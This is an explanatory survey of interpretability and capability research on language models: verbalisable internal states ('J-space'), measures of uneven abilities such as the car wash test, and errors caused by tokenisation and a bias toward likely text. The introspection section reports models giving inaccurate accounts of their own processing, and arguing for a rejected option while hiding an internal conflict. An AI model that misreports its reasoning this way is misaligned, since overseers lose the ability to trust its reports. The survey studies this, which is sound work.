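An Anthropic study from July 2026 examined which internal states a model can report. It drew on global workspace theory, a neuroscientific account of why people can describe and reason about only a little of what their brains do. For example, you can describe a plan to go shopping, but not how your brain adjusts your posture (Anthropic, *A global workspace in language models*, 2026). According to the theory, many specialised processes work separately, and information becomes available for speech and reasoning when it enters a workspace that all of them can use.

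Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude, mainly in Sonnet 4.5. They started with the activations that tend to lead to particular words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would change the model's final activations, for the current token and all later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts:

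J = average of (change in final activations ÷ change in this layer's activations)

word scores = W × J × h

Here h is the layer's list of activations, and W is the table the model uses in its final step to turn activations into token scores. The formula leaves out a rescaling step. The logit lens, described earlier, applies W directly to h, without J. Including J corrects for how the later layers transform the activations. Averaging picks out what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, which may differ from what the model is about to say in one conversation.

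Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction in the activations, and only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that such small combinations can form. The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in a layer's activations.

The researchers told the model to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" scored highly in the J-space just before the model answered "Soccer". When the researchers replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction and changed nothing else, the model answered "Rugby". This result was nearly guaranteed, because they had chosen the directions for their effect on the model's words.

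The better test starts from a concept vector obtained in Lindsey's way. Gurnee and colleagues split each vector into the part inside the J-space, which made up only 6–7% of its variation, and the rest. They then used each part to try to change the answer, at equal strength:

| What the researchers exchanged | New concept among the model's five most probable answers |
|---|---|
| The J-space directions themselves | 88% |
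| The J-space part of the concept vector | 59% |
| The rest of the concept vector | 5% |

When they also kept the J-space from changing in response, the 5% fell to zero. The model's ability to report a concept therefore depends almost entirely on a small part of its representation of that concept.

The sport experiment doesn't show that the model chose soccer early and kept it in mind, since the reading was taken immediately before the answer. In the earlier number-guessing tests, models usually denied having picked any number. Models do better when the prompt names what to hold in mind. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" and "lemon" were in its J-space as it wrote the word "crookedly". Lindsey had found a similar effect with "aquariums". In both studies, models told not to think about something still showed some trace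 of it.

### Information that a model uses but does not report

The J-space also carries reasoning steps that the model doesn't write out. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the spider without writing the word. Swapping the spider direction for the ant direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such problems, swaps like this produced the expected new answer 70% of the time. A model that reports one of these steps could therefore be reporting something it actually uses.

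Other processing does not depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the Spanish direction for the French one. The model said French when asked to name the language, and Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it could still spot a French sentence inserted into the text. The results were similar across eight passages.

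The model wrote in the correct language, so that language must have been represented somewhere in its activations, but its report followed the altered J-space. A sincere-sounding report can therefore be wrong about information the model is successfully using. The same happened with line lengths. When the model continued a text whose lines were all about the same width, it broke its own lines in the right place with no number in its J-space. When the model was asked for the length, numbers appeared there, and altering them changed its answer from 46 to 65 but did not move the line breaks.

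This may help explain why Claude gives a false account of how it adds. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 appeared in its J-space before the answer, 49, so the model might be able to report those results. But its method for adding two numbers might never enter the J-space, which would leave it with only the textbook method to describe. Gurnee and colleagues did not test this explanation.

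A model also may not report a state even when it is able to. The researchers gave a model a choice with no correct answer, then started its reply with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the model's J-space, yet in 88% of cases it argued for that option, with no sign of the conflict in its reply.

These results come mostly from one company's models. The method can only find concepts that have a single-token name, so it would split "prompt injection" in two and might miss a more abstract state altogether. It also lists concepts without showing how they relate. Some readings make no sense, and the researchers don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

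Anthropic invited outside reviews and introduces them in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One is *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory that inspired the study. They exchanged several rounds of comments with Lindsey during the work, and the team changed the report partly in response. This scrutiny is valuable, but it isn't an independent replication of the experiments. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, so outsiders can at least apply the method elsewhere.

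### One mechanism or several

Lindsey's results suggest that Opus 4.1 uses different mechanisms for different kinds of self-report, rather than one general ability to observe itself. It was best at detecting thoughts injected about two-thirds of the way through its layers, while its judgement of whether it had meant to say "bread" depended on a layer just over halfway through. He thinks the most likely explanation is a collection of narrow mechanisms that developed for other purposes, such as recognising words that someone else has put into a reply.

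Gurnee and colleagues found that different reports have more in common. Some attention heads specialise in passing J-space contents from one token to later ones. Switching off the top 1% of them cut the rate at which Sonnet 4.5 named an injected concept from 54% to 9%, while switching off the same number of random heads didn't reduce it. The two findings could both be right if models use separate mechanisms to notice that something is unusual but a shared one to put a concept into words. The 54% isn't comparable with Lindsey's 20%, which also required the model to notice the injection before naming the concept.

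Current evidence suggests that a model's reports about itself are most reliable when they concern a short answer it would give or a single concept it is currently using. Even then, the model may need special training or a carefully worded question. There is little reason to trust its account of how it produced an answer, and its failure to mention a state is no evidence that the state is absent.

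Reports of feelings are even harder to check. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest J-space directions, Claude's descriptions of its own experience became flat and mechanical, and so did its descriptions of a person opening a long-awaited letter. The J-space therefore seems to supply the language for describing anyone's experience, and we can't tell from either result whether Claude has experiences. To separate self-observation from general storytelling, an experiment would have to alter a state of the model without changing how it represents other people, then test whether only its descriptions of itself change.

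## How uneven are models' abilities, and how is the unevenness measured?

Models often misjudge what they can do, so users have to find out for themselves. A model's strengths are also a poor guide to its weaknesses. Researchers have begun to measure this unevenness, but their results depend heavily on the tasks they choose, the people they compare the model with, and the instructions they give it.

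### From a jagged frontier to jagged intelligence

The word "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), a randomised trial of AI assistance on realistic management consulting tasks. According to the summary in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the AI substantially improved the consultants' work on some tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

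Dell'Acqua and colleagues called this a "jagged technological frontier". AI easily does tasks on one side of it but can't do tasks on the other side that seem about as difficult. Consultants whose work got worse could have ignored the AI, so presumably they didn't realise they had crossed the frontier. The experiment measured people working with a 2023 AI system rather than the AI alone. The journal *Organization Science* didn't publish the study until March 2026, according to Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute (2026).

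Karpathy introduced "jagged intelligence" in July 2024 to describe the models themselves. Besides the decimal comparison, his examples included models that could identify thousands of species of dogs or flowers but couldn't tell whether two circles overlap, and models that made senseless moves in tic-tac-toe. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reports that Ethan Mollick, one of Dell'Acqua's co-authors, replied within three minutes with a link to their paper. Karpathy had presented the term as his own, but he conceded that he might have come across the earlier one.

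Karpathy also claimed that in people, unlike in models, knowledge and problem-solving abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. He didn't consider the unevenness of models a fundamental problem, but he expected that fixing it would take more than making the models larger.

### Putting a number on it

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) proposed a way to calculate jaggedness. They first convert a model's score on each task into human standard deviations, which measure how far people's scores typically lie from their average.

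z = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

A model with a z of 1 is one standard deviation better than the average person, and a model with a z of −1 is one standard deviation worse. Morris and colleagues then clip extreme values, for example by counting anything above 3 as 3 and anything below −3 as −3. Without this step, a calculator-like ability far beyond any person's could dominate the result. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the model's clipped scores:

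J = square root of the average of (z − the model's mean z)²

J is 0 if a model is above people by the same amount on every task, or below them by the same amount on every task. With a clipping limit of 3, J is at most 3, which happens when a model is at the upper limit on half of the tasks and at the lower limit on the other half.

Morris and colleagues illustrated the method with two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question mathematics exam for strong school students. The human average was 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5. ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. The human average was 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points.

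Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on AIME, so its z was (13.20 − 6.24) ÷ 3.5 = 1.99. It scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, which gives (41 − 64.2) ÷ 22.8 = −1.02. The mean of the two is about 0.49, and each lies about 1.50 from the mean, so J is 1.50. With only two tasks, J is always half the distance between them. The first two rows of the table are from Morris and colleagues, and the last two apply their formula to hypothetical models:

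| Model | AIME score | z | ARC-AGI-1 score | z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Nearly perfect | 15 | 2.50 | 98% | 1.48 | 0.51 |
| Perfect | 15 | 2.50 | 100% | 1.57 | 0.47 |

Gemini became smoother between the two versions because it improved more on the puzzles, where it had been weak. But even a model that answered everything correctly would have a J of 0.47. Relative to the spread in people's scores, a perfect score is further above their average on AIME than on the puzzles. Some of the fall in J therefore comes from the limited room for improvement on AIME, and some of the remaining jaggedness comes from the tests.

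Adding a task can change the index a lot even when the model stays the same. If Gemini 3 Pro scored two standard deviations below the human average on a third test, its index would rise from 0.91 to 1.76. Clipping can also hide growing unevenness. A model with z-scores of 3 and 1 has an index of 1, which would not change if its first score rose to 10.

Jaggedness also depends on which people the model is compared with. Morris and colleagues described the mathematics baseline as expert performance, while the puzzle baseline is closer to the general population's performance. Comparing the model with ordinary adults on both tests would probably raise its mathematics score and therefore its jaggedness. Morris and colleagues meant the two-task calculation only to show the method and left measuring real models to future research.

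### People are uneven too

Nobody is equally good at everything, so some unevenness is normal. Morris and colleagues therefore compare models with the average of many people. A model with the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses as this average counts as smooth, even if people find some tasks much harder than others.

But averaging people's scores hides how uneven individuals are. A person who is 1.99 standard deviations above average at mathematics and 1.02 below at visual puzzles would have the same index as Gemini 2.5 Pro. How rare such a person is depends on how strongly the two abilities are correlated. If scores followed a normal distribution and the abilities were uncorrelated, about 1 person in 30 would be at least as jagged as Gemini 2.5 Pro on these two tasks. If the correlation were 0.5, about 1 in 380 would be, and about 1 in 14 would match or exceed Gemini 3 Pro's index.

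An index alone therefore doesn't show that a model is more uneven than a person. Comparing the model's index with the distribution of individual people's indexes on the same tasks would be more informative. That would require testing the same people on every task, whereas the averages can come from separate groups.

Another objection, which Morris and colleagues accept, is that the idea is centred on humans. A set of tasks based on human abilities may miss things that models can do and people can't. But for someone deciding which work to hand over to a model, the comparison with people is the useful one, because experience with people shapes what they expect.

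### Which tasks belong in a profile

The index depends on which tasks are included, and Morris and colleagues describe three ways to choose them. A cognitive profile uses broad human abilities such as reasoning and memory, as *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) does. Psychological theories usually divide these abilities into ten to twenty categories, so the profile is short enough to read easily, but it may not predict performance at real work. A profile of practical skills such as coding and writing is easier to apply, but the list of possible skills is very long, with about 14,000 in one European database. A third profile weights tasks by how people use models, but the weights keep changing as that use changes.

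Profiles also depend on what researchers study. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) sorted 15,934 papers on language models into 14 areas of ability. Understanding meaning in language accounted for 22.3% of the papers and reasoning for 21.3%, but six areas each appeared in fewer than 2%. A model could have a serious weakness in one of those six without any popular benchmark revealing it.

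Even a benchmark on one subject can hide large differences. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, cite a result on the mathematics benchmark MATH in which an overall score of 54% concealed scores from 27% to 74% on individual topics. Their own method looks for finer gaps by using a sparse autoencoder to find the concepts that are active in the model as it reads each question. A concept's score is an average over the questions, with more weight on questions where the concept is more active:

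concept score = sum of (score on question × concept's activation) ÷ sum of the activations

Suppose a concept has an activation of 0.8 on a question that the model gets wrong and 0.2 on one that it gets right. Its score is 0.2, which suggests a weakness. This doesn't establish that the concept caused the error, since difficult questions may mention it more often. Bohacek and colleagues tested ten benchmarks with Llama 3.1 8B and found that no question covered 314 of the concepts, about 1% of the total. Many of these concerned legal topics or the assistant itself, while English Premier League football was among the best-covered subjects.

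### The car wash question

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon asked four assistants whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash his car. All four recommended walking, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there.

The software company Opper put the question to 53 models. Its tester's summary, *"Car Wash" test with 53 models* (2026), reports that 11 answered correctly on the first run, but only five did so consistently over ten runs. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were wrong every time. Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that 71.5% of 10,000 people chose driving, the correct answer, and the tester compared this with GPT-5's result. But GPT-5's score shows how often one model was right over repeated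 runs. Each person answered only once, so perhaps 71.5% of people would always get it right.

A single question can't show how general the weakness is, and a correct answer may have the wrong cause. A model that always recommends driving would pass without considering where the car needs to be. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore tested scenarios in pairs. In one version a hidden requirement applied, and in the other a small change removed it. For example, someone who is going to the car wash only to buy a gift card can walk. Their score, selectivity, is

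S = P(cautious choice when the requirement applies) − P(cautious choice when it doesn't)

The cautious choice here is driving. A model that always drives has a selectivity of 1 − 1 = 0, the same as one that always walks. Li and colleagues had human raters judge 141 candidate scenarios, kept 100 on which the raters largely agreed, and ran ten models seven times on each version:

| | Cautious when the requirement applies | Cautious when it doesn't | Selectivity |
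|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 came first on the ordinary questions but fourth on selectivity, because it often applied requirements that weren't there. The human score is somewhat inflated, because the same ratings were used to choose which scenarios stayed in the test.

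The models' remaining failures were mostly of the car wash type, where something has to be present at the destination. They made the right choice 73% of the time in such scenarios and at least 92% of the time with other kinds of hidden requirement, such as a tool that can't do the job. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the average model chose driving only 46% of the time. Li and colleagues used versions of the commercial models from July 2026, so the weakness was still there several months after the car wash question went viral.

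They also measured how strongly seven open models preferred walking to the car wash at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. A model that understood that the car must be at the car wash should recommend driving there at any distance. But the models' preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way on both trips, and the need for the car only lowered it by a roughly constant amount. Six of the seven models recommended walking at short distances and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

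The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving throughout. Distance still affected its scores, but its preference for walking was weak. On a scale where positive numbers favour walking, it scored 0.9 for coffee 10 metres away. Needing the car lowered its scores by about 2.5 on average, enough to make the result negative. It would have passed the original question, but its answer, like the others' wrong ones, would have depended largely on how strongly it favoured walking short distances.

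### The same weakness in a harder test

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built a larger set of 1,145 tasks that are impossible as described but invite calculation, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, using a lighter 50 metres under water, or paying with a photograph of banknotes. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised the problem and declined to go along with it in 54.8% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 44.5%, although it had almost never missed a requirement in Li and colleagues' scenarios.

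Much of this difference probably comes from how the researchers chose their questions. Wu and colleagues rewrote each task until a strong reasoning model failed it, and kept the versions it failed. Choosing questions this way can make almost any ability look poor. They acknowledge that the test exposes weaknesses but does not estimate how common they are in everyday use.

The most useful result is that models sometimes had the relevant knowledge but didn't act on it. GLM-5.1 noticed the problem but still carried out the task in 44.0% of cases, and avoided the trap in 27.1%. When Wu and colleagues asked about the relevant facts without the misleading task, models could often supply them. Someone reading a profile that recorded only the failures would wrongly conclude that the models lacked common sense.

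### Does a gap belong to the model or its setup?

If a weakness disappears when only the surrounding software or instructions change, it comes at least partly from them. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving to the car wash in all 100 trials when it received a short prompt, STAR, that structured its reasoning. When two longer prompts of the kind used in commercial products included the same instructions, it did so in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other.

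Only two of those six correct answers mentioned that the car had to be there, so most may have been right for another reason. With the short prompt alone, every answer mentioned it. Mentioning it is better evidence of understanding than recommending driving, but the experiment had no version in which walking was correct. Li and colleagues did test three general reasoning prompts that way, on four models. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model clearly improved selectivity, and the improvement was slight.

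The harness, the software that connects a model to a test, could have a similar effect on a large benchmark. For example, a hypothetical model might score 60% with the standard harness that every other developer's model uses, and 95% with a harness that its own developer designed to manage its context window.

The weights are the same both times, so the 35-point difference must come from how the software handles information during the task. The standard score is still the fairer comparison between developers and a better forecast for someone who uses the model without the special harness. Morris and colleagues suggest measuring jaggedness both for the model alone and for the whole system, including its tools and interface. Similarly, an accountant could have one mathematics score with a spreadsheet and another without, and an employer would mostly care about the score with the spreadsheet.

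### A common factor and separate gaps

If models that do well on one test also do well on others, their abilities may seem less jagged than the examples suggest. Wu and colleagues' results show this pattern. The correlations between the 12 models' scores on the four kinds of trap, calculated from the published scores, range from 0.76 to 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Some general quality evidently makes a model better at all four.

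This is compatible with large gaps between a model's abilities, because the correlation between two tests doesn't depend on how hard each one is. Suppose three models score 20%, 30% and 40% on one test and 60%, 70% and 80% on another. The correlation is 1, yet every model scores 40 points lower on the first test. If people average 70% on both, all three models share a weakness compared with people, which the correlation does not show. The car wash question revealed a shared weakness of this kind.

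A correlation below 1 also leaves room for differences between models. These are Wu and colleagues' figures for how often four of the models avoided two kinds of trap:

| Model | Tool lacks a needed property | Substitute breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.3% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 46.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.1% | 27.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 6.2% | 11.1% |

Across all 12 models, the correlation between these two columns is 0.78, so the two share about 61% of their variation. The common factor correctly predicts that both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 will beat MiniMax-M2.7, but it can't predict that GPT-5.5 will be much better than Claude with unsuitable tools and much worse with broken rules.

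These correlations come from parts of a single benchmark, so they may be higher than correlations between tests of very different skills. Still, models' abilities seem to rise together, at least in this case, which weakens Karpathy's contrast with people, whose abilities he said rise together. Models differ from people more in which tasks are relatively easy for them. A common factor helps users choose the better model, but they also need to know whether that model can do a particular task.

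### Errors that users cannot foresee

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans gives a mathematical account of that user's problem. He treats possible tasks as points along a line. At some points the model knows the right answer, and between them it has to estimate from the nearest known points on either side. The expected squared error of its estimate is

error = (distance to the left point × distance to the right point) ÷ distance between the two points

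The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. Gans compares this to a bridge whose planks sag more when the supports are further apart. Suppose the gaps between supports alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average gap is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge walks 20% of the distance over short gaps and 80% over long ones. Averaged over the distance walked, the gap is therefore 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

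The average error over a gap is one sixth of the gap's length. In Gans's model, using the AI is worth 1 minus the error divided by q, where q is larger when mistakes matter less, and not using it is worth 0. If q is 1, using the AI is worth about 0.67 on average in a short gap and −0.33 in a long one. A user who can't tell short gaps from long ones gets 0.2 × 0.67 − 0.8 × 0.33, or about −0.13, and is better off not using the AI. A user who can recognise the short gaps and uses the AI only there gets about 0.13. Knowing where the model is reliable can therefore make it worth using even though its abilities haven't changed.

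Doubling the number of supports would shrink the gaps to 1 and 4 metres. The errors would be smaller, but users would still spend 80% of their time in the longer gaps. Gans uses this to explain why larger models can have much better average scores and still make surprising mistakes.

A benchmark tests questions rather than gaps. If its questions resembled users' tasks, 80% of them would also fall in the long gaps, and its average would be accurate. The problem arises when the questions differ from those tasks. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, models this case and finds that an organisation will do worse than the benchmark suggests when it mostly uses the AI for the tasks the AI handles worst.

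A model that gets 95% of contract summaries right but only 60% of tax questions would score 77.5% on a benchmark with equal numbers of both. An accounting firm whose requests were 80% tax questions and 20% contract summaries would get correct answers only 67% of the time. If the developer published the two scores separately, the firm could calculate this before buying. Gans recommends reporting results by category for this reason. This won't help with a weakness inside a category, such as the car wash question within everyday advice.

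## Which weaknesses come from the way a model reads text and computes?

Results by category can warn users about a weakness, but they don't explain it. If a model miscounts the letters in a word, it may have poor information about the letters because its input consists of chunks larger than single letters, it may do too little computation before it answers, or it may favour an answer that is common in its training text. These causes would lead to different mistakes and need different remedies. Much of the evidence comes from models of 2023 and 2024, so each result also needs to be checked on newer models.

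### Letters hidden inside tokens

For a long time, leading models gave the number of r's in "strawberry" as two instead of three. A tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, might divide the word into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model receives three ID numbers instead of ten letters. Nothing in the ID for "berry" shows that it contains two r's, so the model has to learn this from training text that spells words out or discusses their spelling. It then has to add the r in "str" to the two in "berry". Karpathy blames the error on both tokenisation and poor counting. Models also fail when he asks for every third character of a word.

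Reading tokens instead of letters is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because models can learn which letters a token contains. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on spelling 1,000 words that are each a single token. GPT-3.5 spelled 99.8% correctly and GPT-4 99.9%.

The models did much worse when they had to use the letters without writing them out first. GPT-4 correctly joined the first letters of seven words into an acronym 76% of the time, but only 3% of the time with the second letters. For seven words whose second letters spell "PARTIES", it answered "PLEEGET". Tokenisation may be part of the reason, since a word's first letter always starts a token and its second usually doesn't. But people also often form acronyms from first letters and almost never from second letters, so the model had seen far more examples of the first-letter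 task.

A year later, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters. The model still read tokens, but a reasoning model writes out its working before it replies. If it spells the words there, each letter can become a token that attention can find. OpenAI hides the working, so McCoy and colleagues could see only its length, which was far greater for second letters. By late 2024, this weakness had almost disappeared in a model that reasons first, though a model that has to answer at once may still have it.

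"Strawberry" has become a poor test because people have discussed it so widely that a newer model may have learned the answer "three". A better test would use obscure words, each written normally and with spaces between the letters so that every letter gets its own token. If the spaces remove the errors, tokenisation was the cause; otherwise, the problem is counting.

### Stating the answer first

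Karpathy illustrates limited computation with a word problem in which Emily buys 3 apples and 2 oranges for $13, and each orange costs $2. The oranges cost $4, which leaves $9 for the apples, so each apple costs $3.

Someone writing this example for a model's training data could start with "The answer is $3" and then explain it, or could work through the steps and end with $3. Karpathy considers the answer-first version much worse, even though both are correct, because it trains the model to produce the "3" before writing any working. The explanation can then only justify the answer, since it comes too late to help find it.

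Every token gets the same limited amount of computation, perhaps 100 layers' worth, whether the next token is easy or hard to predict. The step-by-step version requires only a small calculation for each token. The model multiplies 2 by 2 before it writes "$4". It can then read that number back from its context window, which serves as its working memory, and subtract it from 13.

Karpathy tested this by telling ChatGPT to answer in a single token. It failed with harder numbers, such as 23 apples and 177 oranges, but succeeded when he let it write out the steps. Models can, however, do more than one operation before writing a token. In the Anthropic study of internal states, Claude Opus 4.5 worked through a sum with three operations before it wrote the answer. The fruit problem also takes three, so a recent model may well solve it in a single token and need written steps only for longer problems.

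*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* cites a 2024 study by Jin and colleagues in which longer written reasoning improved results considerably, even when the added text contained no new information. Karpathy's explanation predicts this, since extra tokens bring extra computation. The finding doesn't prove his explanation, because longer solutions in the training text may also tend to be more careful.

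The order of a reply matters less for current reasoning models, because their working comes before the visible reply. A reply that opens with the answer may still follow plenty of computation. Instructions to answer first mainly harm models that don't do this working beforehand.

### What a fixed number of layers rules out

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) describes the limit more exactly. A transformer, the design behind today's chat assistants, has a fixed number of layers. A longer prompt adds tokens that the transformer processes in parallel, which increases the total computation but doesn't lengthen the longest chain of operations in which each depends on the one before.

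Imagine a ball under one of five cups, and a long list of swaps. The obvious method is to follow the ball through one swap at a time, which for 1,000 swaps takes 1,000 dependent steps, more than the model has layers. Earlier work had shown that a transformer that answers at once can't solve problems of this kind for lists of every length, however good its weights are. (The proof assumes a widely believed but unproven conjecture about computation.)

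Written steps get round the limit because every token the model writes goes back in at the first layer. After each swap, the model can write down where the ball is. It then needs only that position and the next swap. How much this helps depends on how many steps it can write:

| Steps written for an input of n tokens | If n is 1,000 | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Not the cups problem in general |
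| About log n | About 10 | Little more, with no known problem where it helps |
| About n | About 1,000 | Follow the cups, or any process with a fixed number of states |
| About n² | About 1,000,000 | Also work out whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of n | Varies | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of n |

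Merrill and Sabharwal point out that running a large model for as many written steps as the last row requires is probably impractical. Their positive results also show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. These results are for a slightly modified transformer, in which an attention head ignores some tokens completely and divides its attention equally among the rest.

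The negative results concern inputs of unlimited length, so they explain less about everyday mistakes than they first seem to. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a paper on when a transformer can succeed without written steps, cites later work by Merrill and Sabharwal on models whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. The cups example shows why a small increase in depth can let a model handle a much longer input. The model can work out the combined effect of swaps 1 and 2, of swaps 3 and 4, and so on, all at the same time, then keep combining the results in pairs until one remains. This takes 10 rounds for 1,024 swaps, and doubling the number of swaps adds only one round. If each round took four layers, a model with 80 layers could handle about a million swaps.

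So if a large model loses track of the ball after 20 swaps, it probably never learned the paired method in training. The theorem doesn't explain this failure. Following one swap at a time is easy for a model that can write down the ball's position. This fits the earlier magic-trick experiment, in which models that wrote down their numbers did far better than models that didn't.

### What code adds

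With a code tool, the model writes a short program, other software runs it, and the result goes into the context window. Karpathy recommends this for counting. When a model is asked how many dots are in a long row, it guesses a number in one token and gets it wrong. With code, it copies the dots into a Python program that counts them. Python works on individual characters, so tokenisation no longer affects the counting, and Python can count a row of any length. The model still has to copy the dots correctly, but that is easier for it than counting them.

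A model could in principle do the same job in written steps, but it can make an error at each one. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time and never corrects itself, it will get through 1,000 steps without an error only 37% of the time. A program doesn't have this problem, so code is still the better choice for long exact calculations, even with a model that reasons well.

Having a program do the arithmetic might not be enough, because code doesn't help if the model sets up the wrong calculation. Shrestha and colleagues found that very large numbers in word problems often made models' reasoning worse as well as their arithmetic (cited in Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026, *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*).

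### The pull of likely text

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text. McCoy and colleagues inferred that a model should therefore do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant because only one answer is correct. They then looked for tasks that would show this effect.

One was a simple cipher, rot-13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along in the alphabet. "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". The researchers took 100 ordinary sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made less likely versions by replacing some of the words ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?") and very unlikely ones by shuffling those words ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"). GPT-4 had to decode all three kinds, and to do several other tasks with the same sort of sentence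 as the answer:

| Task for GPT-4 | Correct when the answer is an ordinary sentence | Correct when the answer is a shuffled one |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Put reversed words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Translate from Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

These comparisons separate the effect of favouring likely text from the effects of tokenisation and limited computation. Each replacement word had the same number of letters and tokens as the original, and shuffling changed only the order. All three kinds of sentence require the same amount of decoding, so limited computation doesn't explain the difference. Tokenisation doesn't explain it either, especially when the task is to reverse whole words, which requires no knowledge of letters.

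McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule:

P(answer given the input) is proportional to P(input given the answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the coded text, and the second measures how common the answer is in general. In one test, the correct decoding ended with "a bridge of their owl", but GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl". Suppose "owl" fits the coded letters 20 times better than "own", but "own" is 1,000 times more common after those words in ordinary English. Combining the two factors makes "own" 50 times more likely. If the model could decode perfectly, "own" wouldn't fit the letters at all, and it wouldn't matter how common the phrase was. How common an answer is therefore affects the output most when the model is least sure of the task. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that the model carries out this calculation.

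Errors on rarer ciphers fit this account. When GPT-4 had to decode a sentence about a doctor of humanities in which each letter had been shifted 10 places, it produced the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

A model's accuracy also depends on how common the task is. GPT-4 decoded 82% of ordinary sentences when each letter had been shifted one place along the alphabet, and 76% when the shift was three places, which is common because Julius Caesar used it. It decoded only 2% when the shift was two places, though a person who could decode the other two shifts could decode this one as well. GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order with 80% accuracy and into reverse order with 32%, and web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as the reverse. Ascending and descending order are about equally common for numbers, and GPT-4 sorted numbers with 82% accuracy in ascending order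 and 80% in descending order. The pattern isn't perfect. Rot-13, a shift of thirteen places, is the most common cipher in the web text that the researchers checked, but GPT-4 did worse with it than with shifts of one or three.

How common a number is also helps explain poor counting. McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 count lists of 1 to 100 words or characters, and its accuracy followed how often a number appears on the web more closely than how large the number is. It could count a list of 30 correctly but answer "30" for a list of 29. For lists of words, a number's size had no clear effect once they had allowed for how common it was, whereas long lists should be harder than short ones if models simply ran out of computation.

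### Does reasoning remove the pull?

The follow-up with o1-preview found a large but incomplete improvement. On the standard tests, o1-preview did about as well on rare versions of a task as on common ones. It did worse on the rare versions when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by having it sort words that all begin with "i". It also used many more tokens for the rare version of the cipher task, even where its accuracy was the same. Extra reasoning can therefore make up for a weakness, so that it shows up in the time and computation used but not in the accuracy score.

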